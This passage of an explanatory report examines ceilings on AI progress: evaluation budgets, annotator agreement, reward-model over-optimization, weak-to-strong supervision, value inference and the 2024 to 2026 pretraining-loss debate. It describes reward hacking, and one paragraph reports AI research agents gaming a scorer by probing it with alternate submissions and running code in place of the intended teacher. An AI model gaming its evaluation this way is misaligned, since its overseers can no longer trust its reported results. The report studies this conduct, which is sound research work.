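The testers should also report how hard they tried, including the number of attempts, the token budget, the tools, any further training, and the time that skilled people spent improving the setup. GPT-6.2 Astra made twelve attempts on Zero Energy, and by the reasoning behind the rule of three, a system that fails all of twelve attempts could still have a success rate as high as 22%. AISI is working on "minimum informative budgets", which it sets by checking whether more computing time still lets a model complete harder tasks. If it does, a failure at the current budget is weak evidence of inability. The testers also need proof that the task is possible, such as a person or a stronger system having completed it in the same environment.

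The finding should then state the only conditions under which it holds. For a cyberattack, these are the exact version of the model, its safeguards, its starting access, the defences it faced and whether a person helped it. A product name is not precise enough, as the second checkpoint of Mythos Preview shows. AISI took part in an international testing exercise, and its description of the exercise repeats a warning from earlier rounds that "small methodological changes can have a large impact" on results.

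Finally, a finding that a system cannot do something needs a date and a list of events that would make it out of date. A new checkpoint, a better agent program or a large fall in the price of tokens should each lead to a new test. So should the release of a comparable open-weight model, which users can train further and strip of safeguards. In 2026, AISI found that leading open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. If only the best closed models can do something dangerous, a finding that no one can do it with an open model may hold for only a few more months.

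## Ceilings in learning what people value

In value learning, the reward comes from a *reward model*, which predicts people's judgements, usually of which of two answers is better. Progress can stop because the people disagree, because the language model exploits flaws in the reward model, or because the people cannot judge a system that knows more than they do.

### How often people agree

In *GDPval* (2025), a test of AI models on professional tasks, experts in each occupation compared pieces of work without knowing who or what had produced them. The average comparison took over an hour. The experts agreed with each other 71% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if they had chosen at random. An automated grader agreed with the experts 66% of the time.

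Other studies give similar figures. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (Lv, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) recruited 16 experts to compare research reports written by AI and found 71.4% agreement. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports 63% agreement on the same kind of document, rising to about 85% after the annotators discussed their answers. For legal answers, *LegalRewardBench* (2026) reports about 80%, based on a check of 5% of its 1,331 pairs.

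Some published figures are much higher because researchers clean the data first. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports agreement of 0.89, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The researchers collected three to five judgements of each pair, kept the three closest together, and dropped the pair if even those three differed widely. The 0.89 therefore describes the cleaned data, and the original judgements must have been further apart.

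Reward models now do very well on some tests. The best result on RM-Bench, a standard collection of answer pairs, is 96.0% in a comparison reproduced in *Patterning in Practice* (2026). *Skill-RM* (2026) lists a closely related model at 84.1% on RewardBench 2 and 80.0% on JudgeBench. Predicting what real users choose is harder. *DualEval* (2026) tested two reward models on pairs of chatbot answers where a user had clearly preferred one. They predicted the user's choice 71% and 88% of the time for mathematics, but only 60% and 74% for a general mix of questions.

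### Why the agreement rate is not the ceiling

Lv and colleagues treat the experts' 71.4% agreement as a practical upper bound for their model, which matched the experts' verdicts on 65.68% of pairs. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, found the claim that annotators' agreement limits a model's performance in textbook slides, university lectures and well-known papers, but the claim is wrong.

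Suppose one report in each pair really is better, and each expert independently recognises it 80% of the time. Two experts will then agree on 68% of pairs, because both are right on 64% and both are wrong on 4%. But a perfect judge would match any one expert on 80% of pairs and the majority verdict of three experts on about 90%.

Lv and colleagues also used majority verdicts, from at least three experts per pair. If 71.4% is the rate at which two of their experts agree, the best possible score against a majority of three is between 71.4% and 92.1%. It is 71.4% if the experts are unanimous about some pairs and choose at random on the rest, and 92.1% if every pair is equally hard. Guessing scores 50%, so their model has made 73% of the possible progress over guessing in the first case and 37% in the second. The agreement rate alone cannot show which case applies, but asking ten experts about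 each pair would help. Votes of about 8 to 2 on every pair would point to the higher ceiling, and a mixture of 10 to 0 and 5 to 5 would point to the lower one.

Richie and colleagues confirmed by simulation that a model can agree with annotators more than they agree with each other. Two artificial annotators labelled examples with a lot of random error, and a simple model learned from 1,000 of their labels. The annotators scored 0.58 against each other on F1, a measure of accuracy, while the model scored 0.67 against them. The model did better because random errors largely cancel out over many examples. When the annotators relied on information that the model lacked, the model could do worse than they did.

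Errors that people share do not cancel out. If every expert prefers longer reports regardless of content, the experts will agree perfectly, and a model that learns to prefer length will score 100%. Disagreement between people lowers the highest score a model can reach, but what the model learns to value can be better or worse than its score suggests.

People may also disagree because they want different things. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests how well reward models predict which answer suits a particular user, and the best model was right 75.94% of the time. A language model that was given the user's criteria was right 98% to 99% of the time. Much of what looks like noise in a pooled survey may therefore be predictable from information about each person. But *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), which is about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), warns that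 annotators sometimes have no preference and answer only because they have to. In those cases there is no preference to learn, even if researchers ask more people.

### Pushing too hard against a reward model

Even a good reward model makes mistakes, and a language model trained to maximise its scores will learn to exploit some of them. The scores then keep rising while the answers stop improving or get worse, which researchers call *over-optimization*.

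Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the best-known measurements in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human judgements were too expensive, they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on the gold model's comparisons of pairs of answers. They then optimized a language model for high proxy scores and recorded the gold model's scores for the resulting answers.

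They used two methods to raise the proxy score, reinforcement learning and *best-of-n*. Best-of-n leaves the language model unchanged, generates n answers to each question and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. They measured how far each method had moved from the original model using the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*. This is the average, over the new system's answers, of the logarithm of each answer's probability under the new system divided by its probability under the original model. For best-of-n it is ln n − (n − 1)/n.

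With d as the square root of the divergence, the true reward in their experiments followed these formulas:

Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

Here α describes how quickly the true reward rises at first, and β how strongly the proxy's flaws reduce it. Both depend on the reward model and the method. The best-of-n curve has a slope of α − 2βd, which is zero at d = α/(2β), so the true reward peaks there at α²/(4β).

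Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25, and the proxy score happens to equal d.

| Answers per question (n) | Distance d | Proxy score | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 147 | 2 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 22,000 | 3 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 24 million | 4 | 4 | 0 |

Generating about 147 answers works best. Generating 24 million gives answers no better than the original model's, although their proxy score is the highest in the table.

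For reinforcement learning, the true reward peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). If α is 1 and β is 0.5, it reaches a maximum of 1.36 when d is 2.7 and returns to zero when d is 7.4. Gao and colleagues note that the reward formula probably fails very close to the starting point, where its slope is infinite.

A developer normally sees only the proxy score, which rises steadily and doesn't show where the true reward peaks. To find the peak, the developer needs some measurements of the true reward, such as fresh human judgements of answers from several stages of training. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the true reward up to n = 60,000. Measurements from very early in training would be less useful because, at a tenth of the distance to the peak, the term with β lowers the reward by only 5%. This makes β hard to estimate, much like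 the asymptote of a reinforcement learning run.

### What later studies found

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train the language model directly on people's comparisons, without a separate reward model.

It also appears when the reward comes from a *rubric*, a list of criteria that a language model uses to mark each answer. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports an experiment on medical questions in which the true score, measured on a separate test, peaked at 31.2% around training step 240. By step 600 it had fallen to about 28%, while the proxy score had risen to 72%. On science questions, the true score fell 22 points from its peak.

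An imperfect reward model does not always cause the true reward to decline. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that is always too high by the same amount. It ranks answers exactly as the true reward does, so choosing the answer with the highest proxy score does no harm. Depending on how the errors are distributed, the true reward may rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. A developer who sees the true reward drop therefore cannot be certain that the earlier peak was the ceiling.

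Overall accuracy is a poor guide to where the peak will be. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues that the reward model's ranking of the very best answers is what matters, because optimization pushes the language model towards those answers. A reward model could be right about 95% of ordinary pairs of answers and still be useless for choosing between two excellent ones. *RewardBench 2* (2025) likewise concludes that high accuracy on a test of reward models is necessary for good training results but does not guarantee them.

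One recent result comes close to a proved ceiling. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, analyse a simplified model in which the true rewards of possible answers follow a normal distribution. They prove that the average gain over the starting model can never exceed

σ × √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

where σ is the spread of the true rewards, K is the permitted divergence, M is the number of comparisons that people supplied and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given question. The smaller of the two quantities in the inner brackets sets the limit. Once K exceeds the term with M, moving further from the starting model cannot raise the limit, and only more comparisons can.

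That limit rises very slowly as comparisons are added. With p equal to 1 and no restriction on K, it is 3.8σ for 600 comparisons and 5.2σ for 300,000. Doubling the limit from 5.2σ would take about 6.5 × 10²² comparisons. The limit grows without bound, but nobody could pay for enough comparisons to raise it much further.

Aouad and colleagues then tested the predicted growth with a large reward model in place of people. As they increased the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000, the peak true reward rose, very closely fitting a constant plus a multiple of the square root of ln M. For the smallest of their three proxies, a formula with ln M fitted almost as well. The pattern persisted when 33.6% of the labels were reversed at random. If every comparison were equally hard, two annotators that unreliable would agree only about 55% of the time, so low agreement need not stop a reward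 model from improving. However, the experiment did not include mistakes that all annotators share.

These studies could find the peak because they had a stand-in for the true reward. Outside the laboratory, even the stand-in is doubtful. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) checks its training rewards against the unanimous verdict of three leading language models. Each model scored about 80% on a measure of agreement with human graders, roughly the level at which human graders agree with each other. The study therefore calls the panel a stronger reference rather than the truth.

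### A teacher weaker than its student

People may also have to supervise systems that know more than they do. In 2023, Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI proposed studying this problem with a small model as the teacher and a larger one as the student. The larger model learns from the smaller one's labels, mistakes included, and researchers check whether it ends up better than its teacher. The usual score is the *performance gap recovered*:

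(student taught by the weak teacher − weak teacher) ÷ (student taught with correct labels − weak teacher)

The score is the share of the possible improvement over the weak teacher that the student achieves. The ceiling is the student's accuracy when trained on correct labels. If the teacher is right 60% of the time and the student 75%, the score is 75% with a ceiling of 80% and 43% with a ceiling of 95%.

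Researchers often call the accuracy from training on correct labels the "strong ceiling", but it is only the result of one training method. A better method might raise it, and the recovered share would then fall even though the weakly taught student had not changed. A student could also exceed this ceiling, and its recovered share would then be above 100%.

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) used the score to test whether AI agents could do this kind of research. Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods on a set of chat preferences, and the best method recovered 23% of the gap. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days, at a cost of about $18,000, and recovered 97%.

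The 97% is less impressive than it seems because the "correct" labels in the training data were human preferences, including those collected by Wang and colleagues. The student had learned to predict such preferences almost as well as if it had trained on them directly, but it could have learned people's shared mistakes too. The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and programming problems, while another method worked on mathematics but failed on programming. When Wen and colleagues tried a third method with a much larger model and Anthropic's own training system, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise. They suspect that they had not drawn out enough of what the large model had learned.

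The agents also cheated. They could submit predictions and see the score as often as they liked, so an agent could find the right answer to a question by submitting both possible answers in turn, leaving its other predictions unchanged, and seeing which submission scored higher. On the programming problems, some agents ran the code to find out whether it worked instead of using the weak teacher. Wen and colleagues had not foreseen any of these tricks, and they recommend testing the agents' ideas on entirely new data.

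### Measuring progress without a right answer

Calculating the performance gap recovered requires correct labels, which researchers do not have in the case that matters most, where nobody knows the answer. One substitute for the ceiling is the highest score the test allows. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) had AI agents look for ways to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in language models, such as deception and flattery. Their best methods did better than ideas from 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Each method was scored by how much of the gap between the starting score and a perfect score it closed. Because a perfect score may be out of reach, this measure can understate the share of possible progress but cannot overstate it. This holds only for the behaviours that the test covers.

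*Alignment via Generalization* (2026) proposes a second approach, which is to judge the system by measures not used in its training. For example, a developer could train a medical assistant on doctors' ratings and then check it against nurses' ratings and patients' recovery. Improvement on all three would be better evidence than improvement on doctors' ratings alone, although all three could still miss the same thing.

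A third approach is to use questions whose answers people have found but the model has not seen. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) suggests giving research agents projects that were completed after their training data ends. Their work can then be checked against a known answer, but only on problems that people have been able to solve.

Researchers can sometimes show that a model is more accurate than the people who judge it. Xu, Walder and Xu (2021), in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, prove that, with many annotators, the average annotator's true accuracy is at most about the square root of the rate at which pairs of them agree. If pairs agree 71% of the time, the average annotator is right at most 84% of the time. The model's true accuracy is at least the rate at which it matches the annotators' combined verdict, so a model that matched the verdict 88% of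 the time would be more accurate than the average annotator. To show this with only 1,000 test questions, allowing a 5% chance of error in each estimate, the model would have to match the verdict about 90% of the time.

The proof assumes that when the combined verdict is wrong, the model is at least as likely to give the right answer as any particular wrong one. A model trained on the same people's judgements may well break this assumption, because it has learned their mistakes. The proof also assumes that a right answer exists even when the annotators miss it.

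### Values and mistakes can look the same

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment left out a second source of error, the difference between what people choose and what they really want. The strongest result about this difference is in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017), which treats a person's behaviour as the product of two hidden things. A *reward function* gives the value the person places on each action in each situation. A *planner* turns those values into behaviour and includes all the person's biases and errors of reasoning.

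Suppose a woman says she wants to live a long life but smokes every day. The table gives four explanations of what she does.

| What she values | How she turns values into actions |
|---|---|
| Her health, above all | She often gives in to short-term cravings |
| Each thing she does, at the moment she does it | She always takes the most rewarding action |
| The opposite of everything she does | She always takes the least rewarding action |
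| Nothing | She would behave this way whatever she valued |

All four predict the same behaviour, including what she says about her health. Armstrong and Mindermann show that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. More observation cannot help, because their proof already assumes that the observer knows what she would do in every situation. An assistant that tried to serve her without further assumptions could not rule out doing at least half as badly as the worst possible assistant.

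When explanations fit equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation, and they argue that preferring the simplest makes things worse. Any explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour. The last three in the table contain little more than a description of the behaviour and one short rule, so they are close to the minimum length. The first is longer because it has to describe her values and her weaknesses separately. Its opposite, in which she wants to ruin her health and her planner reverses every aim, is about the same length.

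This limit differs in kind from the others in this section. Even if a reward model predicted every human choice perfectly, nobody could tell from the choices whether a preference for long answers was a value or a mistake.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observation alone cannot settle what counts as a value or an error, so anyone who infers values has to add an assumption about it. They do not conclude that values are unknowable. One reply is that people already share many such assumptions. Most people who know the smoker would choose the first explanation, and Armstrong and Mindermann themselves point out that people often agree about when someone is being irrational. Developers could try to build those shared judgements into a system.

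Another reply is to learn people's biases where their goals are known. If researchers pay volunteers to win a game, they can study the volunteers' mistakes and then look for the same mistakes elsewhere. This works only if people reason about their lives the same way they reason about games, which is again an assumption. Evidence from the brain has a similar limitation, because researchers would still need a rule to decide which brain processes represent values and which represent errors.

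A critic could also object to the measure of simplicity, since a program's length depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann admit that the sensible explanation would be the shortest in a suitably designed language. But the language's designer would have built that answer into it.

The most practical response is to learn what a person wants done in a particular task rather than everything the person values, a distinction the AI researcher Paul Christiano drew in 2015. The theorem applies to both, but for booking a flight or correcting a program, ordinary assumptions are usually good enough, and the person can object if they are wrong. Those assumptions are much less reliable for a system that would act for years without supervision or reshape the situations in which people make choices.

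### Does moral progress have an end point?

People's values can change while a system learns them, although we have assumed so far that they don't. Many societies that once accepted slavery and denied women the vote no longer do, and most people now think the change was an improvement. Philosophers disagree about whether such changes bring us closer to a fixed standard.

In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith argues that claims about right and wrong are claims about what everyone would want if they were fully rational and knew the relevant facts. If such people would all want the same thing, their agreement is a fixed target, even if nobody reaches it. If they would not, Smith accepts that there are no moral facts of this kind. Michael Huemer offers historical evidence for a fixed target in a 2016 paper. He argues that many cultures have moved towards equality and away from violence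 over the centuries, and that the best explanation is that people are gradually discovering moral truths.

In *Reconstruction in Philosophy* (1920), John Dewey argued that the aim of moral life is growth itself rather than a final goal, and that any settled ideal would become an obstacle to growth. Philip Kitcher develops a similar view in *The Ethical Project* (2011) and *Moral Progress* (2021), comparing ethics to a technology that people invented to solve the problems of living together. People can recognise a cure for a disease as medical progress without a description of perfect health. In the same way, the abolition of slavery was progress because it ended a terrible wrong, not because it brought society closer to a known ideal. Solving one problem often creates others, so Kitcher does not expect the process to finish.

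Critics can ask how Kitcher distinguishes progress from mere change without a fixed standard. He counts a change as progress if it solves a problem that people would recognise in a discussion that included everyone affected, relied on accurate information and took each person's interests seriously. A defender of Smith could reply that this discussion is also an ideal, and that its conclusions would be the end point Kitcher denies. Kitcher's best defence is that the discussion would have to start again whenever circumstances changed, so new problems might keep arising even if each had a best answer.

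History cannot settle the dispute, because any finite record, including Huemer's trend, fits both views. The trend could also have other causes, such as trade, education or growing wealth.

The two views support different certificates. If Kitcher is right, it still makes sense to say that a system handles a named problem better than its predecessor did, but not that the system has recovered 75% of the gap to perfect values, because there is no total gap to divide by. If Smith is right, that total may exist, but nobody can measure it by surveying what people think today.

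A developer in 1800 who trained a model on the judgements of slave owners could have reported high agreement between annotators and an excellent score on new examples. Kitcher would tell the developer to ask the people who had been left out, starting with the slaves. Smith would ask what the owners would want if they were better informed and reasoned well. The same model would probably have scored lower against either set of answers.

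## Judging a claim that progress has levelled off

Most people hear about a ceiling when a journalist, a company or a critic announces that AI has stopped improving, often without naming the measure, the method or the budget. Anyone judging the claim needs those details first, because one kind of progress can stop while another continues.

### What to ask about an announced plateau

Progress can level off on one measure, such as pretraining loss, benchmark scores or time horizons, while continuing on another. A flat benchmark score may mean only that the test has saturated.

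Anyone judging such a claim also needs to know which method produced the flat results. Developers combine pretraining, reinforcement learning and longer reasoning at the time of use, and any one of these can stop producing gains while the others continue to.

Many plateaus occur because nobody paid for further improvement. In the scaling law L = E + A/Cᵃ, the loss L stays constant whenever the computing power C does, however far L is above the floor E. It helps to check whether the inputs that grew while the score rose, such as computing power, data and research staff, kept growing after the score stopped. If a developer used ten times as much computing power and the score didn't move, the method may be near its ceiling. But a flat score is no evidence of a ceiling if the budget was flat too.

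Comparing different methods also helps identify the cause of a plateau. If a system built differently passes the level where others stopped, the task did not cause the plateau. If several unrelated methods all stop at the same level, the task or the test is a more likely cause. The better system may be unreleased, so public results can look flat for months after a company has passed that level in private.

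Finally, the claim should give a level and a date so that it can be tested. "Pretraining is finished" gives neither, whereas "No OpenAI model will have a loss below 0.85 on this dataset before 2027" gives both, and would have been proved false in 2026.

### How limited methods can add up to steady progress

Suppose each new training method can add at most 20 points to a score. Its contribution follows an S-curve, 20/(1 + e^(−2(t − m))), where t is the time in years and m is the year in which the contribution reaches 10 points. Three methods reach 10 points in years 2, 4 and 6.

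| Year | Method 1 | Method 2 | Method 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 10.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 10.4 |
| 3 | 17.6 | 2.4 | 0.0 | 20.0 |
| 4 | 19.6 | 10.0 | 0.4 | 30.0 |
| 5 | 20.0 | 17.6 | 2.4 | 40.0 |
| 6 | 20.0 | 19.6 | 10.0 | 49.6 |
| 7 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 17.6 | 57.6 |
| 8 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 19.6 | 59.6 |

The total rises by about 10 points a year from year 2 to year 6, although method 1 can add almost nothing more by year 4. Someone judging progress in year 4 would be right that method 1 had levelled off but wrong to conclude that total progress had slowed. They could not tell from the record whether a fourth method was coming. Without one, the total gains 8 points in year 7 and only 2 in year 8.

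Whether the total has a ceiling depends on methods nobody has invented yet. If new methods keep arriving and each adds 20 points, the total grows without limit. If the gains start at 20 points and each is half the one before, the total never passes 40.

A single S-curve can also look like a permanent change of pace. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* suggests that METR's time horizons began rising faster because developers were quickly increasing the computing power they used for reinforcement learning towards the amount they used for pretraining. Once the two were equal, the extra speed would end, leaving the longer-term trend less than a year ahead of where it would otherwise have been.

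### The pretraining plateau of 2024

In late 2024, journalists reported that several leading laboratories were disappointed with their latest large pretraining runs. In January, Caputo (2025) wrote in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* of growing evidence that pretraining "may be hitting a wall" and that major companies were turning to reasoning at the time of use instead. He worried that governments were drafting rules on the assumption that larger pretraining runs were the path to more advanced AI. In February, OpenAI released GPT-4.5, a larger model that it later withdrew.

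Newly published figures make it possible to check these claims. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, December 2026) reports the pretraining losses of Anthropic's models. It also compares losses with scores on the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Jared Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer and was the lead author of the 2020 paper on scaling laws. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models. The last two, o1 and o3, are reasoning models, which OpenAI trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering.

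| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | AECI (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the four, but both reasoning models scored higher on the AECI. Between GPT-4o and o3, the AECI score rose 22 points while the loss barely changed. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning, which the loss does not reflect because it describes the model before that stage. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had almost identical losses, but their AECI scores were 130, 133 and 140.

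Those who said that pretraining had stalled were therefore largely right about OpenAI's models from 2023 to 2025. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz points out that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. He concludes that, with the exception of GPT-4.5, nearly all of the company's progress in between came from later stages of training and the shift to reasoning.

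Claims that AI as a whole had stalled were wrong. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on its index began rising about 90% faster in April 2024, and METR's time horizons began growing 40% faster that October. The size of the acceleration is less certain. Lewis suggests that the two measures may share a measurement artefact, since researchers design benchmarks around the models of the day. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, a test that gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers had not aimed their reinforcement learning at tasks like these. Progress on WeirdML V2 still followed a straight line rather than levelling off.

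The claim that pretraining had reached a limit failed in 2026, when OpenAI's pretraining losses began falling quickly. One explanation for the earlier plateau is a shortage of inputs. *gw's Shortform* (2026) describes it as common knowledge that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. GPT-4.5 fits this account, because OpenAI made that model larger and its loss fell. The model disappointed people because OpenAI's reasoning models had improved much more.

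Gary Marcus now stresses that his 2022 essay "Deep learning is hitting a wall" was about the limits of pure scaling, and he credits much of the recent progress to symbolic tools, such as programs that run and check a model's code. The evidence from 2024 and 2025 mostly supports that narrower claim, since the largest gains did not come from larger pretraining runs. The 2026 pretraining losses are harder for him to explain. They measure the predictions of the network alone, so a code interpreter cannot lower them. If the measurements are sound, the networks themselves must have improved.

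That improvement may not have come from scale, though. IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ calculations in training. He said many recent gains came from better algorithms. Marcus could therefore still be right that scale alone would not have been enough.

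### OpenAI's losses and the change of pace in 2026

In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the losses of the company's models along with a proposal that laboratories agree on common limits. OpenAI measures these losses on a fixed sample of its own code that it keeps out of training. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.913 for GPT-4. It changed little until late 2025, then fell to 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.732 for an unreleased internal model. If the figures are in nats, GPT-4 gave the correct next token a typical probability of 40% and the internal model gives it 48%.

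Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, fitted two connected straight lines to these results, leaving out the internal model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. The second slope depends on a few models released within months of each other, because OpenAI published losses for only 13 models and most of the period since GPT-3.5 comes before the change.

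The cause of the change matters more to a forecaster than its exact size. OpenAI attributes the change mostly to long-term investment in research and computing power, and to a lesser extent to automation, although AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of the company's most recent models.

gw prefers the explanation that OpenAI was catching up. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI could then have applied that research in a few progressively larger runs, using computing power that had built up in the meantime. Outsiders estimate that the largest runs last three to four months, and gw estimates that Spud and GPT-6.2 were about five or six months apart, so there would have been enough time. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but thinks any other explanation would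 have to improve on it, and criticises METR for leaving it out.

If gw is right, the rate of 0.156 a year comes from the steep middle of an S-curve, and progress should slow once OpenAI has used up its backlog. The long-run average would then be a better guide. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to the internal model in November 2026, the loss fell by 0.181 in about 3.7 years, or 0.049 a year.

Mowshowitz reports a more basic worry from the philosopher Toby Ord, that the graph's shape is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible, since OpenAI admits that it has little held-out data. If some of the test code resembles code that newer models saw in training, perhaps because earlier models wrote it, newer models would predict it better without having improved in general.

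A second possible artefact is a change of tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. OpenAI changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz raises the concern that the published figures may not correct for this. If the new tokens were 5% longer on average, GPT-4's loss of 0.913 per old token would equal 0.959 per new token, and the improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-4o would be 0.055 instead of 0.009. An uncorrected change could therefore have hidden progress in 2024 and made the plateau look flatter than it was. It could not explain a change of pace in 2026 unless OpenAI switched tokenizers again.

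Results from other companies make a pure artefact less likely. Microsoft tested its MAI-2 Base model on the same code with the same tokenizer and measured a loss of 0.819, close to that of the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and well below that of GPT-4.5. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article on Kaplan's charts, reports that Anthropic's unreleased November model also had a much lower loss than its predecessors and scored well above the company's best released model on the capability index. Anthropic measures loss on different data and in different units, and Faisal's *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (2026) reports Kaplan's warning that the two companies' curves can be compared in shape but not in height.

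A better check would test all 13 models on fresh text from several sources and report bits per byte, a unit that does not depend on the tokenizer. If the change in pace disappeared on the fresh text, Ord would be right.

### How much is left when nobody knows the floor

Pachocki lists the unknown floor as one weakness of his measure, because OpenAI doesn't know how much of the code is unpredictable. The estimates from the Chinchilla data don't help, because they are for different text split into different tokens.

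The share of the possible improvement that OpenAI has made since GPT-4 is (0.913 − 0.732) ÷ (0.913 − floor). The measurements show only that the floor is no higher than about 0.73. OpenAI has made nearly all of the possible improvement if the floor is just below 0.73, and about a fifth of it if the floor is close to zero. The table gives the share for three possible floors.

| Floor | Share of the distance covered since GPT-4 | Trend must bend by, at 0.156 a year | Trend must bend by, at 0.049 a year | Computing power needed to reach 0.70 |
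|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 69% | Mid-2027 | Mid-2028 | 16 times as much |
| 0.50 | 44% | Mid-2028 | Mid-2031 | 2.3 times as much |
| 0 | 20% | Mid-2031 | Late 2041 | 1.3 times as much |

Each date is when the internal model's loss would reach the floor if it kept falling in a straight line. If the loss is 0.082 above a floor of 0.65, for example, it could keep falling by 0.156 a year for about six months. The loss can't keep falling at the same rate past these dates, and the fall would probably slow sooner, because each reduction gets harder as the loss approaches the floor.

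The last column shows how much harder. Its figures assume that halving the removable loss takes 50 times as much computing power, as in the refit of the Chinchilla data, and that the method stays the same. Pachocki expects the next transformative abilities at a loss between 0.68 and 0.70. At the 2026 pace, OpenAI would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months. With a floor of 0.65, sustaining that pace without better algorithms would take a great deal of computing power, while a floor of zero would hardly affect it.

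An outsider could begin to estimate the floor from figures like these if they knew how much computing power each model used, but OpenAI has not published those amounts with its losses. It also changes its algorithms between models, so a quick fall in loss could come from a low floor or from a better algorithm.

Even if the loss trend did bend near the floor, abilities might not have levelled off. Pachocki expects smaller reductions in loss to bring larger leaps in intelligence as models approach the floor, but little data supports this prediction. He says nobody could have known beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss, and Mowshowitz questions how far the lower loss caused the recent leap in mathematics, since everything about the models was improving at the same time. Still, a certifier who took a flat loss as evidence that abilities had levelled off would be repeating the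 mistake of late 2024.

### What current forecasts assume about ceilings

The panel behind Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) thinks that scaling is running into limits because new high-quality data are becoming scarce and the computing power for leading models costs too much. It expects the next phase to depend on smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason. *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the panel's November report.

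These ceilings apply to budgets and to one method, and the panel assumes that other methods will take over. McCandlish's statement about algorithms supports that assumption. But the panel warned that its report would be out of date by the time anyone read it. The report appeared twelve days before OpenAI's losses, which suggest that pretraining could still yield larger gains than had seemed possible a year earlier.

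Ramez Naam's doubts are about a different measure, the length of real tasks that models complete inside AI companies. At an 80% success rate, Naam estimates this length at about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure is adjusted upward for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Estimates based on capability indexes are 41 times as long, and those based on METR's benchmark are 33 times as long. The AI Futures Project's original 2025 scenario, AI 2027, overestimates the length by a factor of more than 100.

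Naam does not claim to have found a ceiling, and a large gap would not be one, because even a hundredfold gap is less than seven doublings, or about two years at the recent pace of METR's benchmark. His case depends on his other finding, that real task lengths have grown much more slowly than the benchmark predicts. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of Anthropic's recent acceleration. If they are right, progress would slow when spending stopped growing so fast, even if no ceiling were close.

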